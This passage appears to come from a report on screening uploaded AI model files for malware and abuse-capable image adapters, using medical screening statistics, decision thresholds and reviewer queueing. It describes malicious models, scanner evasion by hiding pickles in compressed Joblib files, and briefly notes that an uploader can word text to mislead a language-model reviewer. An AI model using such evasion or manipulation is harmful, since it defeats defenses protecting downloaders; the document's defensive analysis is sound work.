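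Adding a third scanner of the same type doesn't necessarily help. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", all three tools flagged every file, so requiring them to agree would not have removed any false alarms. The overlap was much smaller on 685 harmless files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. PickleScan flagged about 23% of these, while ModelScan could not read about 30% and flagged none of the rest. The benefit of a second scanner can therefore depend on the kind of file.

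### How the US military confirmed HIV infections

In the 1980s the US military tested all applicants for HIV. Most applicants were at low risk, and a false diagnosis would have been devastating, so the programme used a sequence of tests. The first was an ELISA, a cheap test that measures how strongly antibodies in the blood bind to a mixture of virus proteins. Laboratories repeated the ELISA on samples that reacted, and ran a Western blot on those that reacted again. A Western blot separates the virus proteins by size and shows which ones the antibodies bind to. A diagnosis also required a positive result on a second blood sample.

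In *Measurement of the False Positive Rate in a Screening Program for Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infections*, Burke, Brundage and colleagues (1988) measured how often the full sequence of tests gave a false positive. They chose 135,187 applicants from groups in which HIV was very rare, and used several further assays to check stored blood from the people diagnosed as positive. These assays confirmed 14 of 15 positive samples. That is one false diagnosis in 135,187 people, and a PPV of 93% where only about one person in 10,000 was infected. A single test with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have wrongly flagged about 676 of these applicants, for a PPV of roughly 2%.

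The estimated rate is based on only one error, so the true rate could be as high as about one in 24,000 at 95% confidence. The team also rechecked only the positives, so the study does not show how many infections the sequence missed.

Each step catches a different kind of error. Repeating the ELISA catches laboratory mistakes. The Western blot catches antibodies that stick to the virus mixture for an unrelated reason, which would cause another false positive on a repeated ELISA. Testing a fresh blood sample catches a mislabelled tube, which no test on the original sample could detect.

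Running a model platform's scanner twice helps only with crashes and timeouts. If the false flags come from harmless uses of a suspicious function, the second test has to examine what the function does in that file, and it might also use evidence unrelated to functions. The reverse shell that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face was in a repository described as holding a language model that needs about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kB. Comparing those two sizes takes almost no time, and a harmless call to getattr would not affect the result.

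### Eight malicious models among 565 flags

The best field data on how a second test would affect a platform's screening come from the 10,000 models that Ali and Case also ran through four static scanners (ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit). Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, including the eight malicious ones mentioned earlier, for a PPV of 1.4%. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' denylists for harmless purposes. The false positive rate was therefore 5.6%, close to the hypothetical scanner's 6%.

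Of the three models that ModelShield missed, two crashed the loading software before their payloads could run. The third only read a sensitive file. ModelShield does not count this as an attack unless another action follows, such as sending data out, because ordinary software sometimes opens sensitive files too.

If a human review takes ten minutes, as in the earlier audit example, reviewing all 565 flags takes 94 hours, or 11.8 hours per malicious model found. If reviewers check only the models that ModelShield also flags, they have five malicious models to review, plus any false alarms that ModelShield repeats. Ali and Case do not report how many it repeated. If its false positive rate were at the earlier upper limit of 1.2%, it would repeat about seven of the 557 false alarms.

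The first two rows below compare these designs. The third row shows the results if a crash leads to human review, assuming that 5% of the harmless flagged models would also crash.

| Who reviews what | Reviews | Hours | Malicious models found | Hours per find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People review every static flag | 565 | 94 | 8 | 11.8 |
| People review only what ModelShield also flags | 5 to 12 | 0.8 to 2 | 5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
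| People also review models that failed to run | 35 | 5.8 | 7 | 0.8 |

The second stage cuts the work per find by a factor of at least 29, but it loses three malicious models in eight. Reviewing the failed runs as well would take about five more hours and recover two of the three. Finding the last one would take the remaining 530 reviews, or 88 hours. If each review took longer, these hours would rise in proportion, and the comparison between designs would stay the same.

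With only eight cases, ModelShield's sensitivity on models that static scanners flag could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, by the same calculation as before. The 5% failure rate is only an assumption. A platform could measure it in an afternoon, and should, because it largely determines the cost of the third design.

### Uncertain results in the NELSON trial

Lung-cancer screening also produces results that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. CT scans of smokers reveal many small lumps called nodules. Most are harmless, and referring everyone who has one to a specialist would lead to many unnecessary procedures. The NELSON trial in the Netherlands and Belgium therefore sorted scan results into three categories. Broadly, a nodule under 50 cubic millimetres counted as negative and one over 500 as positive. People with nodules in between had another scan about three months later, and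 went to a specialist only if the nodule was growing fast enough to double in volume in under 400 days.

*Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among the men, an average of 9.2% of those screened needed an extra scan, but only 2.1% of screens led to a referral. The 467 referrals led to 203 lung cancer diagnoses, a PPV of 43.5%. Sending everyone with an uncertain result straight to a specialist would have more than quadrupled the number of referrals and lowered the PPV to about 10% at best.

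The second scan used the same machine as the first, but it was still a useful confirmatory test because comparing the two scans showed the nodule's growth as well as its size. Scar tissue that looks like a tumour on one scan will still look like one three months later, but it will not have grown.

Waiting for a second test is much riskier for a model platform than for lung screening. A small nodule rarely becomes untreatable in three months, whereas people may download a malicious model within minutes. After the main study, Ali and Case found a malicious model that posed as a small text model and opened a command shell when loaded. ModelShield caught it within an hour of upload, but it already had 126 downloads. A platform that copies NELSON's middle category needs to withhold the file, or at least put a warning on it, until the second result arrives. Withholding harmless files also hurts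 the people who uploaded them.

### Which test should come first

If the platform acts only when both tests raise a flag, the order makes no difference to which artifacts it catches. It affects only the cost. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of running each test once, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the shares of all artifacts that each would flag. Starting with test 1 costs *c*₁ + *f*₁ × *c*₂ per artifact, and starting with test 2 costs *c*₂ + *f*₂ × *c*₁. Rearranging shows that test 1 should come first when:

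*c*₁ / (1 − *f*₁) < *c*₂ / (1 − *f*₂)

Each side is a test's cost per artifact it clears. A cheap test that flags nearly everything is therefore a poor first stage, because almost every artifact still needs the expensive test.

In Ali and Case's timings, ModelShield takes an average of 17.8 seconds per model, more than its median of 12.3 because a few models are very slow to scan. Running all four static tools takes an average of 12.5 seconds. With 5.65% of models going on to ModelShield, the average total is 13.5 seconds per model, only about a quarter less than running ModelShield on everything.

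Better-chosen static tools would save more time. ModelAudit and Fickling together flagged all 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main scan. ModelAudit missed three, all plain pickle files, and Fickling caught all 19 of the plain pickle files. These results, from the paper's breakdown by file format, contradict its claim that some of the 41 escaped every scanner except ModelShield. The two tools together average 5.8 seconds per model, and running ModelShield on the models they flag would add at most another second to that average. The total would be less than two-fifths of the time needed to run ModelShield on every model. PickleScan alone would be faster still, but it flagged only 23 of the 41, so the other 18 would never have reached ModelShield.

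The result for Fickling and ModelAudit is a little too favourable, because ModelShield found all 41 models and the count leaves out malicious models that all three tools miss. Attackers can also test their files against public scanners before uploading them. In a separate test of 29 known ways to evade detection, ModelShield caught every one, but five got past all four static scanners. Each of the five hid a pickle inside a compressed file made with Joblib, a Python tool for saving objects. A rule that requires both tests to flag a file would let these through, whichever test ran first. A platform could close that gap by sending every compressed Joblib file directly to the runtime test and accepting its verdict alone.

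### Language models as second readers

A language model can read the code or activity log behind a flag and judge whether it makes sense for that kind of model. This is roughly what a human reviewer does, but it costs much less. DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, uses a language model this way on every file, and averaged seven false alarms on 959 harmless files. PickleScan flagged about 275 of the same files. If DITTO ran only on PickleScan's flags, its language model would read about 360 of the benchmark's 1,051 files. On a real platform that share would probably be smaller, since this benchmark contains unusually many files that PickleScan misclassifies.

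Such a design probably would not reduce false alarms much below DITTO's seven, because PickleScan is likely to wrongly flag the same files. It would mainly save money, but it would also miss the malicious files that PickleScan cannot read, at least seven of 92, unless the platform passed unreadable files along too.

Ali and Case had GPT-5.5 read the activity logs of 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared, to look for attacks it had missed. Rechecking cleared models can raise sensitivity, which rechecking flagged ones cannot, but it adds false alarms. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran a system command through a hidden payload, and the researchers added a new detection pattern for it. The command was `touch`, which creates an empty file or updates a file's date, so under a strict definition this was a harmless demonstration. GPT-5.5 also labeled another model malicious with high confidence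 because Python had searched its folders twice while loading, which is harmless. Ali and Case do not say how many such false alarms GPT-5.5 raised in finding that one model.

Two language-model readers may make the same errors, particularly if both are versions of the same model, so a platform should measure that overlap as it would for any other pair of tests. A language model can also be misled in a way that a blood test can't, because the uploader writes some of the text it reads and can word it to sound innocent.

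### JFrog's 96% claim

JFrog sells a second test of its own, the code analysis described earlier. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* gives no error rates for it.

When JFrog announced its partnership with Hugging Face in March 2025, it used the 96% figure in two ways. It claimed that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives" from the other scanners on the platform. Further down the announcement, it reported that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning are false positives. The first figure measures how well JFrog's scanner clears harmless models, while the second measures how often the existing flags are wrong, which doesn't depend on JFrog's scanner.

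If 96% of 1,000 flags are false, 960 of the flagged models are harmless and 40 are malicious. A second test that removes 96% of the false positives leaves 38 of them, so the PPV is 51% if the test keeps all 40 malicious models. A second test that removes every false positive raises the PPV to 100%. The announcement does not make clear which is meant. It also does not report how many malicious models the second test would wrongly clear, which matters because a test that cleared all 1,000 models would also eliminate every false positive.

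The second claim is more believable. Ali and Case found that 98.6% of the static flags in their field scan were false, and Qin and colleagues found that all 21 of the "unsafe" labels they inspected were false too. The first claim has no such support. JFrog itself decided which flags were false, apparently with the method it was promoting, and it profits if customers distrust the free scanners. A fair test would have outside reviewers label a random sample of flags without seeing JFrog's verdicts, then count how many real threats JFrog had dismissed and how many false alarms it had confirmed.

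JFrog's announcement also describes a malicious model that contained no harmful code itself but, when loaded, tried to download and open a second model that did. The other scanners had marked the first file as safe, so a second test run only on flagged files could not have caught it.

### Confirmation when looking at the output is a crime

A reviewer who doubts a flag on malicious code can read the code or run it in isolation, but the obvious way to check an image adapter that may produce CSAM is to generate a picture, which may be a crime. The earlier estimate for one large collection was about 1,830 false flags from Gaussian probing, against perhaps 43 real cases if one adapter in 1,000 was trained on CSAM. For half of the remaining flags to be real, a second test would have to clear about 98% of the wrongly flagged adapters while keeping all of the real ones flagged.

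The weight fingerprint is an obvious candidate for the second test because it draws on different evidence from Gaussian probing. Africa and colleagues compared the two on harmless subjects and found that they performed about equally well, but did not report whether they failed on the same adapters. Both may well fail on the same adapters trained on lawful pictures of children, the group for which a CSAM screen's flags most need a second test.

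Other evidence is available without generating anything, but it is incomplete. Training records are often sparse and easy to falsify. A platform can also compare any sample images posted with an adapter against databases of known abuse images. A match would be strong evidence, but this method cannot detect newly generated images. These checks can confirm some flags, but they cannot show that a flagged adapter is harmless.

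The UK has started to create a legal route for direct testing. In November 2025, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister then taking the Crime and Policing Bill through the House of Lords, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI model could produce CSAM (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material and investigating whether someone built or adapted it to do so. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports abuse images online, as possible testers.

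Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only gives a power to make regulations. A tester has no defence under it until those regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Parliament must first approve the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The regulations may attach conditions and fees to each authorisation. A UK authorisation would offer no protection in the United States.

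The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force as of late August 2026, but once it is, a flag may have legal consequences before anyone has confirmed it. A hosting company is exempt if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file on finding out. The general defence for possessing or supplying such a model is narrower, because the person must also have had no "cause to suspect" what it was. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets no probability at which a flag becomes knowledge or suspicion. A flag with a PPV of 2% hardly amounts to knowledge, but a platform that left such flags unexamined for months would struggle to argue that it had no cause to suspect.

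A separate defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime might protect a reviewer who keeps a flagged adapter to examine it. This defence applies only to the new offence, so it would not cover generating an image. Until authorised testers exist, the safest design is for a platform to withhold an adapter that two image-free tests have flagged and refer it to an organisation that may lawfully hold such material, although nobody has measured the PPV of those flags.

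## Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

No matter how many tests a platform runs, it only gets a probability that an artifact is dangerous, and somebody has to decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. The right cut-off depends on how much good an action does when the flag is correct and how much damage it does when the flag is wrong. A 2% chance of malicious code may justify a warning on the page, but it would not justify telling the police that the uploader is a criminal.

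### The threshold probability

Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a dangerous artifact, which is mainly the harm that its users escape, and let *C* be the cost of acting on a harmless one. If an artifact is dangerous with probability *p*, acting pays when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The two sides balance at the threshold probability:

*p*ₜ = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

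The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this approach to treatment decisions in 1980, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the "profit" of treating a sick person and the "loss" from treating a healthy one. Only the ratio of the two matters, so neither needs a monetary value. The threshold is 1% if *B* is 99 times *C*, and 50% if they are equal. The ratio is usually a matter of judgement, and sensible doctors may choose different ones.

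### Choosing between a label, a hold, removal and a police report

Actions differ in how much good they do when correct and how much harm they do when mistaken, so each has its own threshold. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software, used to respond to suspected malware by removing the project, which destroys its history. It then added a "quarantine", which stops people from easily installing a project while administrators investigate. They can restore the project intact if the report proves false, as PyPI (2024) explained in an August review of its security work. A mistaken quarantine does much less harm than a mistaken removal, so administrators can quarantine a project on weaker evidence.

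The table below uses invented costs, measured in units of the damage done by one wrong warning label. Each row compares an action with the next milder one, because the platform could always choose the milder one instead.

| Action | Added benefit if dangerous | Added cost if harmless | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning label instead of nothing | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Hold for review instead of a label | 600 | 19 | 3.1% |
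| Removal instead of a hold | 100 | 180 | 64% |
| Police report as well as removal | 500 | 10,000 | 95% |

If removal were the only option, its total benefit would be 1,000 and its total cost 200, so the threshold would be 17%. With a hold available, the threshold for removal rises to 64%, because the hold already prevents most of the harm and removal adds little. At these costs, a PPV of 1.4% justifies a label but not a hold, and the 36% that the hypothetical pair of tests reached justifies a hold but not removal.

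Each label becomes less useful as the number of labels grows. At a threshold of 0.3%, the platform would accept up to 300 wrong labels for each right one, and users would probably stop reading labels well before the ratio got that high. A label also helps only if the person downloading the artifact wants to avoid the danger. A public warning on an adapter trained to produce CSAM would advertise it, so the mildest useful action there is a hold.

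### Net benefit and decision curves

Comparing whole screening designs requires adding up their correct and wrongful actions. Net benefit does this in a single number. For *N* artifacts, with *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives:

net benefit = *TP* / *N* − (*FP* / *N*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

The last factor equals *C* / *B*, so it converts wrongful actions into the number of correct ones they cancel. At a threshold of 1%, for example, 99 wrongful actions cancel one correct one. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, and a screen with a negative net benefit does more harm than good.

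In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which is based on this measure. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted something more useful to doctors than AUROC and easier to use than a full model of every consequence. A decision curve plots a test's net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Readers find their own threshold on the horizontal axis and choose whichever option is highest there.

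*B* and *C* are hard to measure and, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* acknowledges, unknown in most applications. Drawing the curve over a range of thresholds avoids the need for exact values. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still find that one option is best across every ratio they consider plausible.

### Acting on 565 flags

The four static scanners that Ali and Case ran on 10,000 models raised 8 true flags and 557 false ones. Acting on all of them has a positive net benefit only if 8 × *B* exceeds 557 × *C*, which means that missing a malicious model must be at least about 70 times as bad as acting wrongly against a harmless one. The break-even threshold always equals the PPV, because acting on every flag beats doing nothing exactly when the PPV is above the threshold. Here both are 8 / 565, or 1.4%.

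The next table gives points on the decision curves for three designs. Net benefit is per 10,000 models, in units of one malicious model caught. The last column assumes that ModelShield confirms five of the malicious models and repeats seven of the false alarms, which was the earlier upper estimate.

| *B* / *C* | Threshold | Act on all 10,000 models | Act on every static flag | Act only if ModelShield agrees |
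| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.8% | −492 | −19.9 | 4.7 |
| 70 | 1.4% | −135 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.5% | −42 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −2.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.0 | 7.9 | 5.0 |

When *B* is 70 times *C*, acting on raw flags is only as good as doing nothing, while the two-stage design has a net benefit equal to catching nearly five malicious models. Acting on raw flags is the better choice only when *B* is more than about 183 times *C*, because the three malicious models that ModelShield misses then outweigh the 550 wrongful actions it prevents.

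People could also review all 565 flags before the platform acts. If they judged every one correctly, the platform would catch all eight malicious models with no wrongful actions, but it would pay for 565 reviews. Reviewing every flag is better than acting on the raw flags as long as one review costs less than one wrongful action. That is surely true of removals but may not be true of warning labels, since ten minutes of an engineer's time could easily cost more than a mistaken label on a model that nobody downloads.

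### How far the ratio of 70 can move

The figure of 70 rests on eight finds and several assumptions, and some of them matter much more than others.

| Assumption | *B* / *C* needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| As measured | 70 |
| Sampling error in the eight finds (95% interval) | 35 to 160 |
| A false positive rate of 0.7%, as DITTO had on its benchmark, with all eight still caught | 9 |
| 1 dangerous model per 100,000, as might apply when rescanning a whole platform | 5,600 |
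| Only 2 in 41 of the finds counted as dangerous | 1,450 |

The last row assumes that real-world malware is as rare among the eight finds as in Ali and Case's main list. If the other finds are harmless demonstrations by researchers, acting on raw flags looks like very poor value. The case definition and the base rate can therefore change the answer by a factor of about twenty or more, while sampling error changes it by a factor of only about two in either direction.

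*B* is also less than the total harm a malicious model could do, because acting rarely prevents all of it. Some users will already have downloaded the file, and the attacker may come back. If acting prevents half of the harm, the total harm has to be about 140 times the cost of a wrongful action.

### Who pays for each error

| Cost | Who bears it | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the scanner | Platform | An average of 17.8 seconds per model for ModelShield |
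| Reviewing a flag | Platform staff, volunteers or outside researchers | About a minute per package, according to PyPI administrators; ten minutes per model is an assumption |
| A wrongful label, hold or removal | The uploader and the artifact's users | No measured cost in the scanner studies |
| A missed dangerous artifact | People who download it, and anyone whose data they hold | Download counts, but seldom infections or losses |
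| Too many false warnings | Everyone who relies on the labels | JFrog argues that people ignore them, but did not measure the effect |

Researchers have measured the platform's own costs best, and these costs matter least in setting the threshold. A platform that considered only its own costs would also set the threshold badly, because it pays for reviews but other people suffer most of the harm from the dangerous models it misses.

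One campaign gives a rare indication of the harm in money. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face. They were disguised as small versions of the language model Qwen2 and installed software that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. People downloaded them more than 32,000 times, though nobody knows how many machines were infected. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

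That is roughly $160 per repository. If that were the whole harm, and acting prevented all of it, acting on raw flags would be worthwhile only if a wrongful action cost less than about $2.30. But the attacker's income doesn't measure the victims' losses. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, and cleaning one compromised server could easily cost more than $160. Removing repositories may also achieve little. After Hugging Face took down the first wave, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

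### What PyPI's administrators would tolerate

Few platforms have stated how many false alarms they would accept. PyPI's administrators did so in interviews for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022), retitled *Bad Snakes* in 2023. The interviewees were two PyPI maintainers and one academic researcher. PyPI was then receiving about 20,000 releases a week, and administrators removed about 20 of them as malicious. The administrators considered a false positive rate of 0.01% too high. They would accept at most 0.001% for a scanner that checks packages after publication, and a lower rate for one that blocks packages before publication.

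These limits are stricter than they sound. A scanner with a 0.01% false-positive rate would raise two false alerts a week. If it also caught all 20 malicious packages, its PPV would be 91%, and the administrators would still have turned it down. At 0.001%, it would raise one false alert every five weeks.

A threshold above 91% would mean that wasting one minute does over ten times as much harm as catching a piece of malware does good. That could be reasonable for PyPI, because its own scanner would have added little. Security companies and independent researchers already scanned PyPI for the publicity, discarded the false alarms themselves and reported the rest. The maintainers also said that many malicious packages have almost no real downloads, and that a skilled attacker could always evade an automated check. The volunteers also had very little time, since 20 genuine alerts at a minute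 each would have used up the 20 minutes a week that an administrator was willing to spend.

The scanners available then were far from meeting the limit. Vu and colleagues tested three on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. The lowest false positive rate in any test was 14.9%, which would mean almost 3,000 false alerts a week, or 50 hours of work at a minute each. When two of the tools scanned all of a package's Python files, they flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Newman told Dark Reading that the return didn't justify the effort at the time.

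Later scanners came much closer. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that its developers ran on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five and a half weeks. It flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. The other 31 were false alarms, 25 of them test demos and six of them pranks. They gave a false positive rate of 0.048%, nearly fifty times the administrators' limit, yet the PPV was 78% and there were fewer than six false alarms a week. A limit on the false positive rate would rule out this tool, but the invented costs above would justify even removing packages based on its flags alone. The test did not measure how much malware the detector missed.

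PyPI has reduced the harm from mistakes instead of waiting for a scanner that makes none. In December 2024, PyPI (2024) described a plan to quarantine projects automatically after "enough credible reports", but it had not yet defined "enough" or "credible". Outside researchers still do much of the scanning, according to PyPI (2026). PyPI (2025) says it handled more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day.

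### Premarital HIV testing in Illinois

A screen can also fail because each find costs too much, even if false alarms are few. The cost per find is the cost of testing one artifact or person, divided by the share of tests that lead to a confirmed case:

cost per find = cost per test / (*p* × *Se*)

From January 1988, Illinois required both partners to take an HIV test, at their own expense, before they could get a marriage licence. In the first six months, eight of the 70,846 people tested were positive (Turnock and Kelly, 1989). *Mandatory Premarital HIV Testing* (Ranelli, 2003) gives an estimated testing cost of $2.5 million, or $312,000 per case, compared with $2,000 per case in the state health department's counselling and testing programme.

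Testing 70,846 people cost $2.5 million, or only about $35 each. The cost per case found was high because the base rate was only 11 per 100,000. If a test in the other programme cost the same, its $2,000 per case would mean that about one person in 57 was positive. Counselling presumably made each test there more expensive, so the true share was probably higher.

Bernard Turnock was not neutral. He ran the health department whose programme performed so well, and *Thompson repeals unpopular premarital AIDS testing law* (Thompson, 1989) notes that he publicly criticised the marriage law. But a gap of more than 150 to one would still be large after a generous allowance for bias.

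The $312,000 also omits the law's effect on people's behaviour. Marriages in Illinois fell by about 14% while the law was in force and rose markedly in neighbouring states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Test Rule Brings 14% Drop in Illinois Marriages*. Illinois repealed the law in September 1989. Louisiana had already dropped a similar law after six months, having found a handful of cases among some 15,000 people. Texas had written a base rate into its law, under which testing would begin only if prevalence reached 0.83%, which it never did.

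A rare target can still be cheap to find. Ali and Case's main scan of Hugging Face found 41 malicious models among 105,000. At 17.8 seconds per model, that is about 13 machine-hours per find, or less than $3 if a suitable machine rents for 20 cents an hour. The target in Illinois was about as rare, but each test cost $35. Human review is the part of model screening most like the Illinois programme, since it takes 11.8 hours per find when people check every static flag.

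An average can also hide how much review the last few finds require. In the earlier comparison, the eighth malicious model alone took 88 hours. A platform deciding whether to extend a screen should compare the cost of the additional finds with the harm they would prevent, or with the cost of a cheaper way to find the same artifacts.

### Testing popular artifacts more thoroughly

Illinois had a cheaper alternative, which was for the health department to test people at higher risk. A platform can likewise reserve its more expensive tests for some artifacts, but it should consider the likely harm as well as the likelihood of danger, because malicious code does no harm in a model that nobody downloads.

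Downloads are very unevenly distributed. In the Qwen2 campaign, one repository accounted for 28,412 of roughly 32,000 downloads. The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found had 2,428 downloads in total, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

Popularity lowers the threshold for a hold, though only up to a point. Suppose a hold stops *d* downloads. If the artifact is dangerous, each person spared gains *h*. If it is harmless, the uploader loses *u* and each person kept waiting loses *w*. Then:

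*p*ₜ = (*u* + *w* × *d*) / (*u* + *w* × *d* + *h* × *d*)

With invented values of 50 for *u*, 1 for *w* and 100 for *h*, the threshold is 34% when the hold stops one download, 5.7% when it stops ten and 1.5% when it stops a hundred. It never falls below about 1%, because wrongly holding a popular model also inconveniences many people. Popularity is a better reason to test an artifact more thoroughly than to hold it on weak evidence, since a test that runs in the background delays no one.

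Such a test might have caught a malicious repository on Hugging Face in May 2026. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, that script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by the security company HiddenLayer. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

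A scanner for pickle files would have found nothing, because the malicious code was in the script. ModelShield would probably have missed it too, since it loads models through their usual software on Linux, and the attack worked only on Windows. A person reading the script would have had a much better chance of catching the attack, because the script switched off a security check on its web connection, decoded a hidden address and ran whatever command it found there. Spending ten minutes on each day's 20 fastest-rising repositories would take reviewers three hours and 20 minutes a day.

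HiddenLayer considers the download count almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 likes came from accounts whose names looked automatically generated. Attackers can therefore manipulate the numbers used to choose which artifacts get a closer look. Here that would have backfired by bringing the repository to a reviewer sooner. But someone could also inflate the counts of many harmless repositories to waste reviewers' time.

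Impersonation is a second reason for a closer look, and a program can check for it by comparing names and descriptions with those of well-known publishers. The malware that Ali and Case found included models posing as versions of Qwen2, MiniLM and Llama. Many honest uploaders also reuse the names of well-known models they adapt, so a match should lead to a further test rather than an immediate hold.

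Waiting for downloads to accumulate is too slow when attackers compromise an artifact that is already popular. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for working with language models. PyPI received the first report after 79 minutes and quarantined the package 72 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Two other attacks that spring lasted 90 and 42 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). Because the platform already knows which artifacts are popular, it can hold each new version of them until a more expensive test has finished. A runtime scan typically takes 12 seconds and would cause little delay, but a human review could hold up an urgent security fix for hours.

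Download counts predict harm poorly when an attacker is targeting one company, because a single download may be enough. A platform that runs extra tests on popular artifacts therefore still needs to run the tests that take little compute on everything else.

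## Matching the number of flags to the reviewers available

Holding an artifact for review helps only if somebody has time to review it. A platform can estimate the work in advance:

review hours per day = uploads per day × flag rate × hours per review

Ali and Case sampled new Hugging Face uploads at a rate of 2,500 a day, though the platform's total may be higher. At that volume, their four static scanners, with a flag rate of 5.65%, would produce about 141 flags a day. If each review takes 15 minutes, rather than the ten assumed so far, reviewing the flags would take about 35 hours a day. About two of the 141 flagged models would be malicious.

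A reviewer who spends six hours a day on flags can finish 24, so six reviewers can finish 144. With 141 flags to review, that leaves almost no slack.

### Why delay soars near full capacity

Flags arrive unevenly. Reviewers who run out of work on a quiet morning cannot save the idle time for a busy afternoon. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before a review starts. If *λ* flags arrive per day and the team can finish *μ*:

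average wait = chance that every reviewer is busy / (*μ* − *λ*)

This version assumes that flags arrive independently at random and that review times vary widely around their average. As *λ* approaches *μ*, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Reviewers | Reviews they can finish per day | Share of their time in use | Chance that all are busy | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
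| 5 | 120 | 100% | 100% | keeps growing |
| 6 | 144 | 98% | 95% | 2.1 hours |
| 7 | 168 | 84% | 58% | 8 minutes |
| 8 | 192 | 74% | 33% | 2 minutes |

Hiring a seventh reviewer cuts the wait from two hours to eight minutes. With six reviewers, an extra 18 seconds per review would be enough to make flags arrive faster than the team could review them. With five, the backlog grows by 21 flags a day, and after a month a new flag waits more than five days. These waits count only working hours, so a flag raised on Friday evening may also go unreviewed over the weekend.

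Real flags probably don't arrive independently, because attackers upload in batches, and so do honest people who publish twenty versions of one model. Near full capacity, flags that arrive in batches of *b* wait roughly (*b* + 1) / 2 times as long as flags that arrive one at a time. For batches of 20, the average wait would be nearly four working days with six reviewers and two or three hours with seven.

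If the platform withholds every flagged file until someone reviews it, the uploaders of about 139 harmless models a day have to wait.

### One pass over the whole platform

Existing repositories are a larger problem than new uploads. At the same flag rate, screening all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face once would produce about 185,000 flags and 46,000 hours of review. The team of six would need three and a half years to finish, working every day and reviewing no new uploads.

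The pass would also find few malicious models for the time spent. If 1 in 100,000 models already online is malicious, as in the earlier example, it would find at most about 33, each requiring roughly 1,400 hours of review, compared with about 18 hours for each one found among new uploads. It therefore seems better to review new uploads first, unless the platform has reason to think that something dangerous and popular has been online for years.

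The cheapest way to shorten the queue is to run a second test before human review. If people reviewed only the models that ModelShield also flagged, the 141 daily flags would fall to at most three, or 45 minutes of work, but the screening would lose sensitivity, as described earlier.

### Flags that nobody opens

A platform with too few reviewers has to leave some flags unopened. If it publishes those files anyway, its screen is less sensitive than its scanner:

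share of dangerous artifacts stopped = scanner's sensitivity × share of flags reviewed × reviewers' sensitivity

Two reviewers could open 48 of the 141 daily flags. If they picked at random, they would catch about 34% of the malicious models, even if the scanner flagged all of them. They would catch more by opening the highest-scoring flags first, if the scores help at all to distinguish malicious models from harmless ones. A simple denylist gives them little basis for ranking, since most of its flags come from the same few functions.

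The platform could also raise the scanner's threshold until its reviewers can handle all the flags, which here means a flag rate of 48 / 2,500, or 1.9%. It misses some dangerous models either way, but a deliberate limit lets it choose which models go unreviewed, whereas a backlog tends to drop whatever arrived at a busy time.

### People miss targets that are rare

The last factor in the formula, the reviewers' sensitivity, also depends on the base rate. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When Wolfe's team cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

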